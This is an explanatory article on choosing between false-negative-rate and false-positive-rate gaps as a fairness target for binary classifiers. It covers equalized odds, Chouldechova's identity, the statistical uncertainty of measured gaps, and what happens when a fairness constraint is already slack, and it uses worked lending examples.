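# Choosing Between False-Negative-Rate and False-Positive-Rate Gaps as a Fairness Target

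## False positives, false negatives and gaps between groups

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't, or defendants who will reoffend and those who won't. Its mistakes often fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness measure this unevenness by comparing error rates between groups, and many then train or adjust the classifier to bring the rates closer together. But a classifier has two error rates, and groups can differ greatly in one and hardly at all in the other, so anyone trying to close a gap has to choose which one.

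### The four cells and the two rates

The positive class is whatever outcome the classifier's designers want it to detect, whether or not that outcome is good. For a lender, it may be people who will repay, and for a court, it may be people who will commit another crime.

Once the true outcomes are known, each case falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table. A true positive is a case in the positive class that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is one that it labels negative. A false positive is a case in the negative class that the classifier labels positive, and a true negative is one that it labels negative.

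The false positive rate (FPR), FP / (FP + TN), is the share of the negative class that the classifier labels positive. The false negative rate (FNR), FN / (FN + TP), is the share of the positive class that it labels negative. Many papers report the true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, instead of the FNR. Since TPR = 1 − FNR, the gap between two groups in TPR has the same size as their gap in FNR but the opposite sign. The base rate is the share of a group that belongs to the positive class.

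A hypothetical lender uses a classifier to predict which applicants will repay, so a positive label favors the applicant. The lender trained it only for accuracy, with no fairness constraint, which fairness researchers call a baseline classifier. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (would repay) | 500 | 200 | |
| True positives | 400 | 120 | |
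| False negatives | 100 | 80 | |
| Negatives (would not repay) | 500 | 800 | |
| False positives | 50 | 72 | |
| True negatives | 450 | 728 | |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.8% | 0.2 points |

A member of group B who would repay has a 40% chance of being refused, compared with 20% in group A. People who would not repay are approved at about the same rate in both groups. The classifier gets 84.9% of the 2,000 cases right overall, and an auditor who compared only the accuracy of the two groups would find almost no difference. Group B has so many people who would not repay, most of them correctly refused, that the wrongly refused repayers barely lower its accuracy.

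Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, list other error rates that divide by the number of predictions instead of the number of true cases. One is the false discovery rate, the share of positive labels that are wrong. In the lending example, 50 of group A's 450 approvals (11%) go to people who will not repay, compared with 72 of 192 (37.5%) in group B. So the two groups can have nearly equal FPRs even though approvals are wrong much more often in group B.

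### Equalized odds and its two halves

The standard definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted one, and 1 for positive. With two groups the requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

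The y = 0 half makes the FPRs equal. The y = 1 half makes the TPRs equal, and with them the FNRs.

Equalized odds differs from demographic parity, which requires the classifier to give positive labels to the same share of each group, regardless of true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank that can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying equalized odds. A third of the experienced workers in the example repay their mortgages on time, as do a tenth of the young workers. At one setting, the bank preselects exactly 30% of each group and wrongly turns away 30% of the good payers in each. This satisfies demographic parity and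 the equal-FNR half of equalized odds, but the FPR is 0.10 for the experienced workers and 0.26 for the young.

Hardt and colleagues also proposed keeping only the y = 1 half, which they named equal opportunity. They reasoned that Y = 1 usually stands for the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, the definition requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it sets no requirement for how lenders treat those who would default.

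The main reason to choose equal opportunity over equalized odds, which also equalizes false positive rates, is that equalized odds is expensive. Hardt and colleagues tested the definitions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group and a lender who profits only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cut-off for everybody, black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that difference and still earned 92.8% of the maximum profit, while equalized odds earned 80.2%. To meet equalized odds, the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the scores predict worst. One cut-off per group is also no longer enough, so the lender needs two and has to decide at random for applicants who score between them.

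Exact equality is hard to achieve, even for just one half of equalized odds, so constraints usually include a tolerance, ε, which is the largest gap they allow. For the FNR, the condition becomes |FNR of A − FNR of B| ≤ ε, and the FPR condition has the same form. socialfoundations' *Constraints*, a page of software documentation, describes a tolerance for equalized odds and for each of its halves separately. With ε set at 0.05, the invented lender fails the FNR condition by a wide margin but already passes the FPR condition.

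### "Equal opportunity" can mean either rate

Hardt and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" for equal FNRs, but some papers from Google use it for equal FPRs. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product's policy. They define the term by FPRs because a positive label in their system triggers an action against the user, and they add that a symmetric definition is possible for FNRs. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) adopt the FPR definition in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* and mention the FNR version in a footnote.

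The two senses of equal opportunity disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the invented lender describes its classifier as a detector of defaulters. The positive class is now the people who would not repay, so a repayer whom the lender refuses changes from a false negative to a false positive. The FPRs become 0.20 and 0.40 and the FNRs become 0.10 and 0.09, although the lender's decisions are the same. Equal opportunity in the Hardt sense and in the Google sense then protect the same people, those who deserve the good outcome and might not get it.

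The phrase "false negative gap" has no moral content until someone specifies the positive class. This matters most when a researcher takes a definition from one dataset and uses it on another, because the formula is easy to reuse even where the reason for choosing it may not apply. The convention that positive means desirable is also shaky. Bargh and colleagues adopt it, but one of their examples is the diagnosis of a disease, which a doctor may desire but a patient presumably doesn't.

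Some authors avoid the ambiguity by giving equal FPRs a separate name. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call them "predictive equality" in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which studies decisions to detain defendants before trial. The positive class there is people who would commit a violent crime if released. Bargh and colleagues split equalized odds into predictive equality for the FPR and equal opportunity for the TPR. Recent work still follows the Hardt usage. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines equal opportunity as the y = 1 case of equalized odds, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) treats FPR parity as the complement of equal opportunity. It is safest to name the rate and state the positive class.

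### Signs, ratios and single scores

Papers also differ in how they report a gap. Zafar and colleagues subtract one group's rate from the other's and keep the sign, so a reader can see which group has the higher error rate. Prost and colleagues take the absolute value, which shows only the size of the gap.

Beutel and colleagues report the gap in FPR as a ratio rather than a difference. Their original model had an FPR 5.3 times as high for one user group as for everyone outside it, but they withheld the underlying rates as sensitive. A ratio of about that size could come from rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, or from 50% and 9%, which would affect people very differently. Only the first pair would fall within a tolerance of 0.05 on the difference.

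Reports that combine both gaps into one number are the most misleading for this purpose. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, computes the TPR difference and the FPR difference and returns the larger one, according to its *Common fairness metrics*. For the invented lender, that is 0.20. The number is correct, but readers cannot tell from it that almost all the unfairness is in the FNR.

AIF360, another toolkit, averages the signed FPR and TPR differences. With group B as the unprivileged group, the lender's average is −0.105, which equals neither of its gaps. The two differences can also offset each other, as a contributor to Fairlearn noted in a GitHub discussion. Zafar and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which a classifier makes both errors more often for one group, with an FPR of 0.33 against 0.08 and an FNR of 0.26 against 0.12. The FPR difference is 0.25 and the TPR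 difference is −0.14, so the AIF360 average is 0.055. That average would make the classifier look nearly fair, so anyone choosing a target needs to see both gaps.

### Three ways to narrow a gap

Engineers can constrain the gap during training, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier whose gap stays within ε. The true gap is awkward to optimise, so Zafar and colleagues use a proxy constraint, which limits a smoother substitute for the gap. Their substitute is the covariance between group membership and how far misclassified people lie from the decision boundary.

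Developers can instead add a penalty to the training loss. Beutel and colleagues penalise correlation between predictions and group membership within the negative class. The penalty's weight sets how much accuracy the model may lose, but reducing the correlation does not guarantee a smaller gap.

Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and set a different decision threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. This requires knowing each person's group when making the decision. Beutel and colleagues did not have that information for most users, and Zafar and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law may forbid a decision-maker to use it.

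All of these methods work on either rate. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists TPR parity and FPR parity as separate options, both for constraints during training and for adjustments afterwards. The software enforces whichever one the user picks, without evaluating whether it was the right choice.

The choice of target is sometimes clear because only one gap is large. On COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, both gaps are large, and either is a plausible target. In the Adult census data, where the usual task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, one gap is much larger than the other. Zafar and colleagues created synthetic data with an even clearer difference. They drew the positives of both groups from the same distribution and the negatives from different ones, then trained an ordinary classifier for accuracy. It was right 85% of the time, with an FNR of 0.14 in both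 groups and an FPR of 0.25 in one and 0.06 in the other. An engineer who had chosen equal FNRs in advance, even for good reasons, would have found them equal already and might have declared the classifier fair despite the gap in FPRs.

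## Why one gap can be small while the other is large, and how to check

Most classifiers give each person a score and label everyone above a threshold as positive. At a given threshold, the FPR depends only on the scores of the negative class and the FNR only on the scores of the positive class. Comparing two groups therefore involves four separate sets of people. The positives in the two groups can have similar scores even when the negatives do not, as in the synthetic data that Zafar and colleagues built.

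The invented lender has the opposite problem. It approves about 10% of defaulters in each group, but 80% of group A's repayers and only 60% of group B's. This could happen if the lender knows less about group B, perhaps because its members have shorter credit histories. The classifier then gives most of group B a score near the group's base rate of 20%, which is too low for approval. Refusing these applicants is a serious error when they would have repaid, but it doesn't raise the share of defaulters who are approved.

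In face recognition, the positive class is pairs of photos of the same person, so a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2019 that differences between demographic groups were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. The two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives occur when two people's faces look similar to the algorithm, whereas false negatives depend strongly on image quality.

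Beutel and colleagues traced part, but not all, of the FPR gap in their policy classifier to a difference in the mix of items between groups. Several people rated each item, and the average rating shows how clearly the item follows or breaks the policy. Among items that followed the policy, those from the sensitive group more often had average ratings close to the cut-off, and the classifier makes more false positives on such items.

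### Chouldechova's identity

The two error rates come from different people, but an equation connects them through the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive labels that are right. The group has pN positives, of whom the classifier finds (1 − FNR)pN. It also has (1 − p)N negatives, of whom the classifier wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N. The ratio of wrong to right positive labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

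FPR × (1 − p) / ((1 − FNR) × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Solving for the FPR gives the identity in Chouldechova (2016), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The invented lender's PPV is 0.889 in group A and 0.625 in group B. The identity reproduces both of its FPRs:

| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.125 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
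| 1 − FNR | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| FPR (product of the three) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The lender's FPRs are nearly equal only because large differences between the groups happen to cancel out. Group B's lower base rate alone would cut its FPR to a quarter of group A's, but its approvals are much less reliable, which raises its FPR almost to group A's level. If group B's base rate rose to 30% while its PPV and FNR stayed the same, its FPR would be 0.154, and the lender would have an FPR gap as well.

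Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can have the same FPR or the same FNR, but not both. Suppose the lender had a PPV of 0.889 and an FNR of 0.20 in both groups. The FPRs would then be 0.10 and 0.025, and an auditor would find a gap only in the FPR, caused entirely by the difference in base rates.

### Why unequal base rates usually produce gaps of opposite sign

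*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains the usual pattern with a caving trip that is too dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organiser knows people's stride lengths but not their heights. A stride of 160 means an 80% chance of being over six feet for both men and women. Stride length is therefore a calibrated score, meaning that a given value implies the same probability in every group. The organiser excludes everyone with a stride of 160 or more. In Long's figures, this wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men short enough to go (50%) and 20 of the 100 such women (20%).

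Men under six feet tend to be closer to six feet than women under six feet, so a larger share of them have long strides and are wrongly classed as tall. Women over six feet tend to be only just over it, so the organiser misses a larger share of them than of the tall men. The group with the higher base rate, here the men, therefore has the higher FPR and the lower FNR.

A second invented lender has both gaps. Its score is always 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and equals the true chance of repaying in either group. Of 1,000 people in group C, 300 score 0.2, 200 score 0.5 and 500 score 0.8. In group D, the numbers are 500, 200 and 300. The base rates of repayment are 56% in group C and 44% in group D.

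| | Group C | Group D | Gap (C − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves only scores of 0.8 | | | |
| FPR | 0.227 | 0.107 | 0.120 |
| FNR | 0.286 | 0.455 | −0.169 |
| Lender approves scores of 0.5 and 0.8 | | | |
| FPR | 0.455 | 0.286 | 0.169 |
| FNR | 0.107 | 0.227 | −0.120 |

The gaps have opposite signs at both thresholds, but the FNR gap is larger when lending is strict and the FPR gap is larger when lending is easy. Both gaps disappear at the extremes, because a lender that approves everyone has an FPR of 1 and an FNR of 0 in every group, and a lender that approves no one has the reverse. An auditor who measures the gaps at one threshold should measure them again if the lender changes it.

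The example also shows that calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs, although Chouldechova treats equal PPVs as a consequence of calibration. When the lender approves only applicants who score 0.8, the PPV is 0.80 in both groups. When it also approves those who score 0.5, the PPV is 0.714 in group C and 0.68 in group D, because a larger share of group C's approved applicants scored 0.8.

Long goes too far in claiming that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. If a calibrated score predicted perfectly in group C and poorly in group D, group C would have no false positives or false negatives, whatever its base rate. Chouldechova's claim that the pattern will "generally" hold is safer.

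### Three sign patterns

Gaps come in three patterns:

- One gap only. The groups' scores match within one class but not within the other. The first invented lender comes close to this, with an FNR gap of −0.20 and an FPR gap of 0.01.
- Opposite signs. One group's scores are higher in both classes, so it has more false positives and fewer false negatives. Beutel and colleagues saw this in their sensitive groups, which had the higher FPRs but generally lower FNRs, although they had little data on the FNRs.
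- Same sign. The score separates the classes less well in one group, which then has more errors of both kinds.

Relabelling the positive class swaps the FPR and the FNR but does not change the pattern. Reporting the TPR instead of the FNR reverses the sign of that gap, which makes the pattern look different. The second lender's FPR and TPR gaps are both positive, so a reader could easily think that one group does worse on both error rates.

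Absolute values hide whether the FNR and FPR gaps have the same sign or opposite signs. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) keeps the signs when comparing the FPR gaps of different models, for a related reason. Two models can have gaps of the same size that disadvantage different groups, and comparing absolute values would miss that difference.

### How the evaluation sample changes the gaps

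Both rates also depend on which members of each class are in the evaluation data. Adding positives at random changes accuracy and PPV but not the FPR or the FNR, because the FPR and the FNR are each calculated within a single class. Adding cases that are harder to classify does change them. An auditor who tested the invented lender only on applicants near the threshold would probably find that both rates were much higher, and might find different gaps too.

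Beutel and colleagues found that different ways of generating the evaluation data gave significantly different results. They propose comparing FPRs only between items with the same average human rating, then averaging the gaps across ratings. The auditor still has to choose the weights for that average. Equal weights treat every rating as equally important, while weighting each rating by its share of the sensitive group's items comes closer to what the group's members experience.

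Two groups can also have the same error rate overall when their rates differ within subgroups. Chouldechova warns that even if black and white defendants had the same overall FPR, their FPRs could still differ among defendants with similar criminal records.

A real lender usually does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor can therefore count true and false positives from the lender's records but cannot tell false negatives from true negatives, and so cannot compute either error rate without further information or assumptions.

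### Floors, ceilings and ratios

The gap between two rates cannot exceed the higher of them. If every group's FPR is below 5%, the FPR gap is within a tolerance of 0.05 however unevenly the errors fall. The FNR gap is also small when a classifier flags far fewer people than there are positives in each group, because it must miss almost all the positives and every FNR is close to 1. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a Los Angeles programme whose staff could prepare help for only 150 people, while 18,374 had a new case or booking in the next six months. The FNR was above 99% for every racial group.

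Suppose the FPR is 2% in one group and 8% in another. The difference is six points, the same as between 42% and 48%. But people in the negative class are four times as likely to be wrongly labeled positive in the second group as in the first, compared with only 1.14 times at 42% and 48%. If the classifier flagged a tenth as many people and the FPRs fell to 0.2% and 0.8%, the ratio would still be four, but the difference would shrink to 0.6 points, which is within almost any tolerance.

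Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios to differences, arguing that differences can obscure disproportionate harm where errors are rare. The ratio of the higher rate to the lower equals 1 + (gap / lower rate), so for a fixed gap it grows as the lower rate approaches zero.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends against ratios. She generated sets of 10,000 decisions with a known amount of discrimination and checked how well each measure recovered it. When only 10% of decisions were positive and 90% of people belonged to the protected group, the ratios indicated strong discrimination where there was almost none. When 90% of decisions were positive and the protected group was the same size, the simple difference was close to zero even when discrimination was near its maximum. She measured shares of positive decisions,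 not error rates, but the arithmetic is the same.

Žliobaitė chooses to divide the difference by the largest difference possible at the same overall rate. For two equally large groups with FPRs of 2% and 8%, this gives 0.60, because the gap is six points and could not exceed ten with 5% flagged overall. For 42% and 48%, it gives 0.07. Than instead suggests setting a minimum value for the ratio's denominator. With a minimum of 1%, the ratio for 2% and 8% stays at four, but the ratio for 0.2% and 0.8% falls to 0.8 and no longer raises an alarm. Than accepts this because ratios of two tiny rates can reflect negligible fluctuations.

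Ratios also depend on which of two complementary rates the auditor uses. FNRs of 99.2% and 99.4% have a ratio of almost 1, but the matching recalls of 0.8% and 0.6% have a ratio of 1.33. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) compares recalls for this reason when a programme has few places. Any single figure can mislead when rates are near 0% or 100%, so an auditor should report both groups' rates and the counts behind them.

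### The standard error of a gap

A measured gap is an estimate from a sample, and another sample would give a different one. If the two groups' rates are r₁ and r₂, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ).

The measured gap will be within two standard errors of the true gap about 95% of the time. For the FPR, n counts only members of the negative class, and for the FNR, only members of the positive class. These counts are easy to mix up, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) describes n for the FPR as the number of positives, which is the count for the FNR.

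The invented lender's FNR gap is estimated from 500 repayers in group A and 200 in group B. Its standard error is √(0.16/500 + 0.24/200) = 0.039, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.12. The FPR gap of 0.01 is estimated from 500 and 800 defaulters. Its standard error is 0.017, so the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04. The lender clearly has an FNR gap, and its FPR gap is very probably within a tolerance of 0.05.

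Now suppose the auditor has data on only 100 members of group B, of whom 20 would repay. The lender refuses 8 of them, so the FNR is still 0.40 and the gap is still −0.20. But the standard error is √(0.16/500 + 0.24/20) = 0.111, and the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.02. With so few repayers, a gap that was clear with 200 repayers could be due to chance. The FPR is less uncertain because the sample includes 80 defaulters from group B. If 7 of them get loans, the FPR gap is 0.0125 with a standard error of 0.034.

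Even so, the interval for the FPR gap now runs from about −0.05 to 0.08, so the auditor cannot say that the gap is within 0.05. Žliobaitė notes that failing to detect discrimination does not prove its absence, because the sample may be too small. To show that a constraint would be slack, an auditor needs the whole interval to lie inside the tolerance. With an FNR near 0.40 in both groups, estimating the gap to within five percentage points either way requires about 740 positives per group, or about 3,700 people at group B's base rate.

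Published audits sometimes use far fewer cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, including at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. Even so, one of its comparisons of TPRs by race, on diabetes hospital data, uses only 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If the true TPR were 0.5 in both groups, the standard error of the gap would be 0.118, so a gap of 20 points would be unremarkable. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula assumes independent cases and the readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients.

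With very small groups, rates can also take only a few values. If group B has only 20 repayers, each one moves its FNR by five points. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) show how uneven the resulting scores are and note that the TPR is undefined for a group with no positives and the FPR for a group with no negatives. They recommend comparing a small group's score with the scores that chance would produce if the group performed like a larger reference group. In their example, a group of 100 scores 80% against a reference rate of 75%, which is higher than about 90% of the results chance would give.

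### Why measured gaps are too large on average

Sampling error also makes absolute gaps too large on average. When the true gap is zero, positive and negative errors in the measured gap cancel out over many samples, but they no longer do once an auditor takes absolute values. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates an average absolute gap of 1.99 points for two groups with 500 and 2,000 relevant cases and identical true rates of 0.5. When the true rates are 0.50 and 0.55, the average overstatement is only 0.04 points.

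The bias is therefore worst near zero, where an auditor is trying to decide whether a gap exists. When the true rates are equal, the measured absolute gap averages about 0.8 times the standard error. For the invented lender's FPRs, that average is 1.3 points, more than the one point the auditor measured. For the diabetes comparison, it would be about nine points.

Averaging absolute gaps over time does not correct their upward bias. Ceross and Zhu consider a model update that raises the true gap from zero to five points. The measured increase averages only 3.05 points because the old model's gap looks larger than it is. Averaging ten reporting periods reduces the spread of the estimates by two thirds but leaves them centred on the same wrong value. Averaging the signed gaps before taking the absolute value would avoid most of this error, at least if the gap kept its direction.

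More groups make the problem worse. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups and tried six common measures of disparity, including the one Fairlearn uses, the difference between the highest and lowest rates. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look less fair across languages than across age groups only because there are more languages.

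Lum and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which auditors get by resampling their own data, do not solve this problem. They ran 1,000 simulations in which 100 groups had identical true rates, and the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value. After they corrected for both the original sampling error and the extra error from resampling, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

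They then applied the correction to a model trained on Adult, where the positive class is people who earn over $50,000. The usual intervals showed clear differences in TPR by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero, so the data were not enough to tell whether the TPRs differed. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and only some of them were high earners.

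Ignoring these errors can cause false alarms in small groups and missed harms in large ones, according to surveys that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites. The simplest remedy is to report a confidence interval with each gap. *Same Model, Different People* gives some evidence that intervals identify the fragile results. It reran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap still passed or failed a limit of 0.05. The verdict changed for 6 of the 17 gaps whose interval included 0.05 and for none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. Many of the verdicts share data, so these are not 60 independent tests.

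Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, examined how often uncertainty would change an organisation's response to a gap. A rule based only on the gap's size recommended action in 32 of 38 audits of benchmark data. A stricter rule that also considered uncertainty and the number of positives recommended action in only 8 of those 32, with more data collection in 20 and monitoring in 4. However, in simulations where real gaps were very rare, the stricter rule often delayed action too long.

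## What happens when the constrained gap is already near zero

An engineer who constrains a gap wants the most accurate classifier among those whose gap is small enough. With h standing for a classifier, the problem is

minimize error(h) subject to |gap(h)| ≤ ε.

If the baseline's gap is already within ε, the baseline itself is the solution, and the constraint changes nothing.

### Slack and binding constraints

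The baseline h₀ has the lowest error of all the classifiers that the training method can produce. A constraint can only remove classifiers from that set. If h₀ satisfies the constraint, no other classifier that satisfies it has a lower error, although one might tie with h₀. The argument also holds for the smooth training loss that most algorithms minimize in place of the error.

A constraint that h₀ already meets is slack, and one that rules h₀ out is binding. The difference also shows up in the Lagrange multipliers, which are the weights that turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The engineer minimizes

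error(h) + λ₁(gap(h) − ε) + λ₂(−gap(h) − ε),

where λ₁ and λ₂ cannot be negative. At the solution, a multiplier gives the price of the constraint, which is roughly how fast the error would fall if the engineer loosened ε. For a slack constraint both multipliers are zero, because with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 the expression is just error(h), which h₀ already minimizes.

The hypothetical lender's FPR gap is 0.01. If its engineers constrain that gap with ε = 0.02, they get the same classifier, and its FNR gap remains −0.20. The lender could still truthfully report that its classifier satisfies an equal-FPR constraint with no loss of accuracy.

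A constraint binds only when ε is below the size of the baseline's gap. If the engineers try eleven tolerances, from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.02, the FNR constraint binds at ten of them, but the FPR constraint binds only at zero.

In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) used real data to find the point at which a constraint on a different measure becomes active. They required the share of positive labels in each group to be at least δ times the share in the other, so a higher δ is stricter. The constraint became active at a δ of about 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult, but only at about 0.7 to 0.8 on a dataset of law students. Setting δ to 0.5 would therefore have changed the Adult model but not the law-school model.

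### OmniFair step by step

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, describe a system that checks for slackness before doing anything else. The user supplies the groups, the rate to compare and the tolerance. The system then maximizes

accuracy + λ × gap,

where the gap is the rate in the first group minus the rate in the second. A single λ, which may be positive or negative, replaces the two multipliers.

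OmniFair works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, because it can express both terms as weights. Each correct label adds 1/N to accuracy, where N is the number of people. If the person is a positive in the first group, a correct label also lowers that group's FNR by 1/P₁, where P₁ is the number of positives in the group. Adding the two effects and multiplying by N gives the person's weight. With P for positives and M for negatives, the weights are:

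| Constraint | Positives, first group | Positives, second group | Negatives, first group | Negatives, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 1 − λN/P₁ | 1 + λN/P₂ | 1 | 1 |
| FPR | 1 | 1 | 1 − λN/M₁ | 1 + λN/M₂ |

Under the lender's FNR constraint, the weights are 1 − 4λ for group A's repayers and 1 + 10λ for group B's. At λ = 0.05 they are 0.8 and 1.5, so misclassifying a repayer in group B counts almost twice as much as misclassifying one in group A. An FPR constraint leaves every repayer's weight at 1, so even when it binds, it does not directly push the algorithm to find more of B's repayers.

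Zhang and colleagues then prove a monotonicity lemma. As λ rises, the gap on the training data never falls, and as λ moves away from zero in either direction, accuracy never rises. To see why, take λ₁ < λ₂ and the best model for each. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own λ:

acc₁ + λ₁gap₁ ≥ acc₂ + λ₁gap₂

acc₂ + λ₂gap₂ ≥ acc₁ + λ₂gap₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(gap₂ − gap₁) ≥ 0, so gap₂ is at least as large as gap₁. If λ₁ is zero or more, the first line then implies that acc₁ is at least as large as acc₂. (Two slips in the paper may confuse readers: a table of coefficients reverses the signs for both error rates, and the commentary on the lemma swaps the directions for accuracy. The weights and the lemma's inequalities are right.)

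The lemma makes the search for λ simple:

1. The algorithm trains a model with λ = 0, which gives everyone a weight of 1. If the gap is within ε, line 3 of the algorithm returns this model and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, it orders the groups so that the gap is negative, tries λ = 1, and keeps doubling λ until the gap is no longer below −ε.
3. It then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer, until it has found the smallest λ that meets the constraint to within 0.0001. By the lemma, the smallest λ gives the most accurate model.

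With the lender's FPR constraint, the algorithm stops at line 3 whenever the tolerance is 0.01 or more. An engineer who received the model without a record of λ could not tell that the algorithm had made no adjustment.

### Covariance limits and penalties

Zafar and colleagues limit a covariance instead of the gap. They train an unconstrained classifier, measure its covariance c*, and then train new classifiers with the limit c = m × c*, lowering m from 1 towards 0. This works well when c* is large, but when c* is close to zero, the limits at m = 1 and m = 0 are almost the same, so the sweep produces nearly identical classifiers.

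The researchers constrained only the FPR on their first synthetic dataset because the baseline's FNRs were already equal. They left the entries for an FNR-only constraint blank in their results.

A finer sweep does not help. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, ran a covariance method with 100 limits on real data and 1,500 on synthetic data, evenly spaced between zero and the unconstrained value. If the lender's engineers spaced 100 tolerances evenly across their FPR gap of 0.01, neighbouring tolerances would differ by 0.0001. Approving or refusing one more defaulter changes a group's FPR by at least 0.00125, so most of the tolerances would have the same effect as their neighbours.

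Engineers can also add the gap to the training loss as a penalty. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) mentions this option but prefers a constraint because it gives explicit control over how much unfairness remains. With a penalty weight w, the engineer minimizes loss(h) + w × gap(h)². The resulting classifier's sum can't be higher than the baseline's, so its loss can exceed the baseline's by at most w × gap(h₀)². For the lender, that limit is 0.0001w with an FPR penalty and 400 times as large, 0.04w, with an FNR penalty. A penalty has no cut-off like ε, so even a tiny gap has some effect, but it is noticeable only if w is very large.

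Zafar and colleagues compared their method with a simple penalty loop. The loop finds the people the baseline misclassifies in the group with the higher error rate, then retrains with increasing penalties on those errors until the gap is within ε. If the baseline's gap is already within ε, the loop never starts. As printed, the loop tests the signed gap, so a large negative gap would also prevent it from starting. Testing the absolute value avoids this problem.

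### What this does to an experiment

Researchers usually compare fairness methods by plotting accuracy against the remaining gap at several tolerances. If the baseline model already meets the constraint at every tolerance, the curve shrinks to a single point, the baseline. Every method that starts from the same baseline and leaves it unchanged when it meets the constraint will produce that point, however good or bad the method is.

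When Zafar and colleagues constrained the FPR on their synthetic data, both their own method without group membership and the penalty loop nearly closed the gap, but their method was 80% accurate and the loop only 65%. If they had constrained the FNR instead, both methods would have returned the baseline, which was 85% accurate. A reader would have concluded that the two methods were equally good and that fairness didn't reduce accuracy.

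Claims that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline model's gap. Khatti and colleagues plot accuracy over a wide range of δ and conclude that models can satisfy fairness constraints without losing accuracy. But on the law-school data, the constraint was inactive until δ reached about 0.7, so most of the flat part of the curve shows the accuracy of an unconstrained model. Even at δ = 0.8, their law-school model met the constraint with a little room to spare, while their Adult model was exactly at the limit. They report where the constraints become active, so readers can discount the flat part.

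OmniFair's comparison is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report how much accuracy each method lost when it had to bring the demographic parity gap within 0.03. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the losses ranged from 0.9 to 2.5 points. On a bank-marketing dataset, three methods lost 0.1 points and a fourth gained 0.1. These small changes might mean that the baseline gap was already small, or that a large gap could be closed with little loss of accuracy. Two other methods could not meet the tolerance on the bank data, which suggests that the baseline did not already meet it, but the table of losses does not include the baseline gaps.

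A curve with one point doesn't prove that the constraint was slack. When Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier covariance method by Zafar's group on Adult, they got the same best model for every ε. They attribute this to the method's settings, which don't reliably control the trade-off. A researcher has to check the baseline's gap to tell whether the constraint was slack or the settings were at fault.

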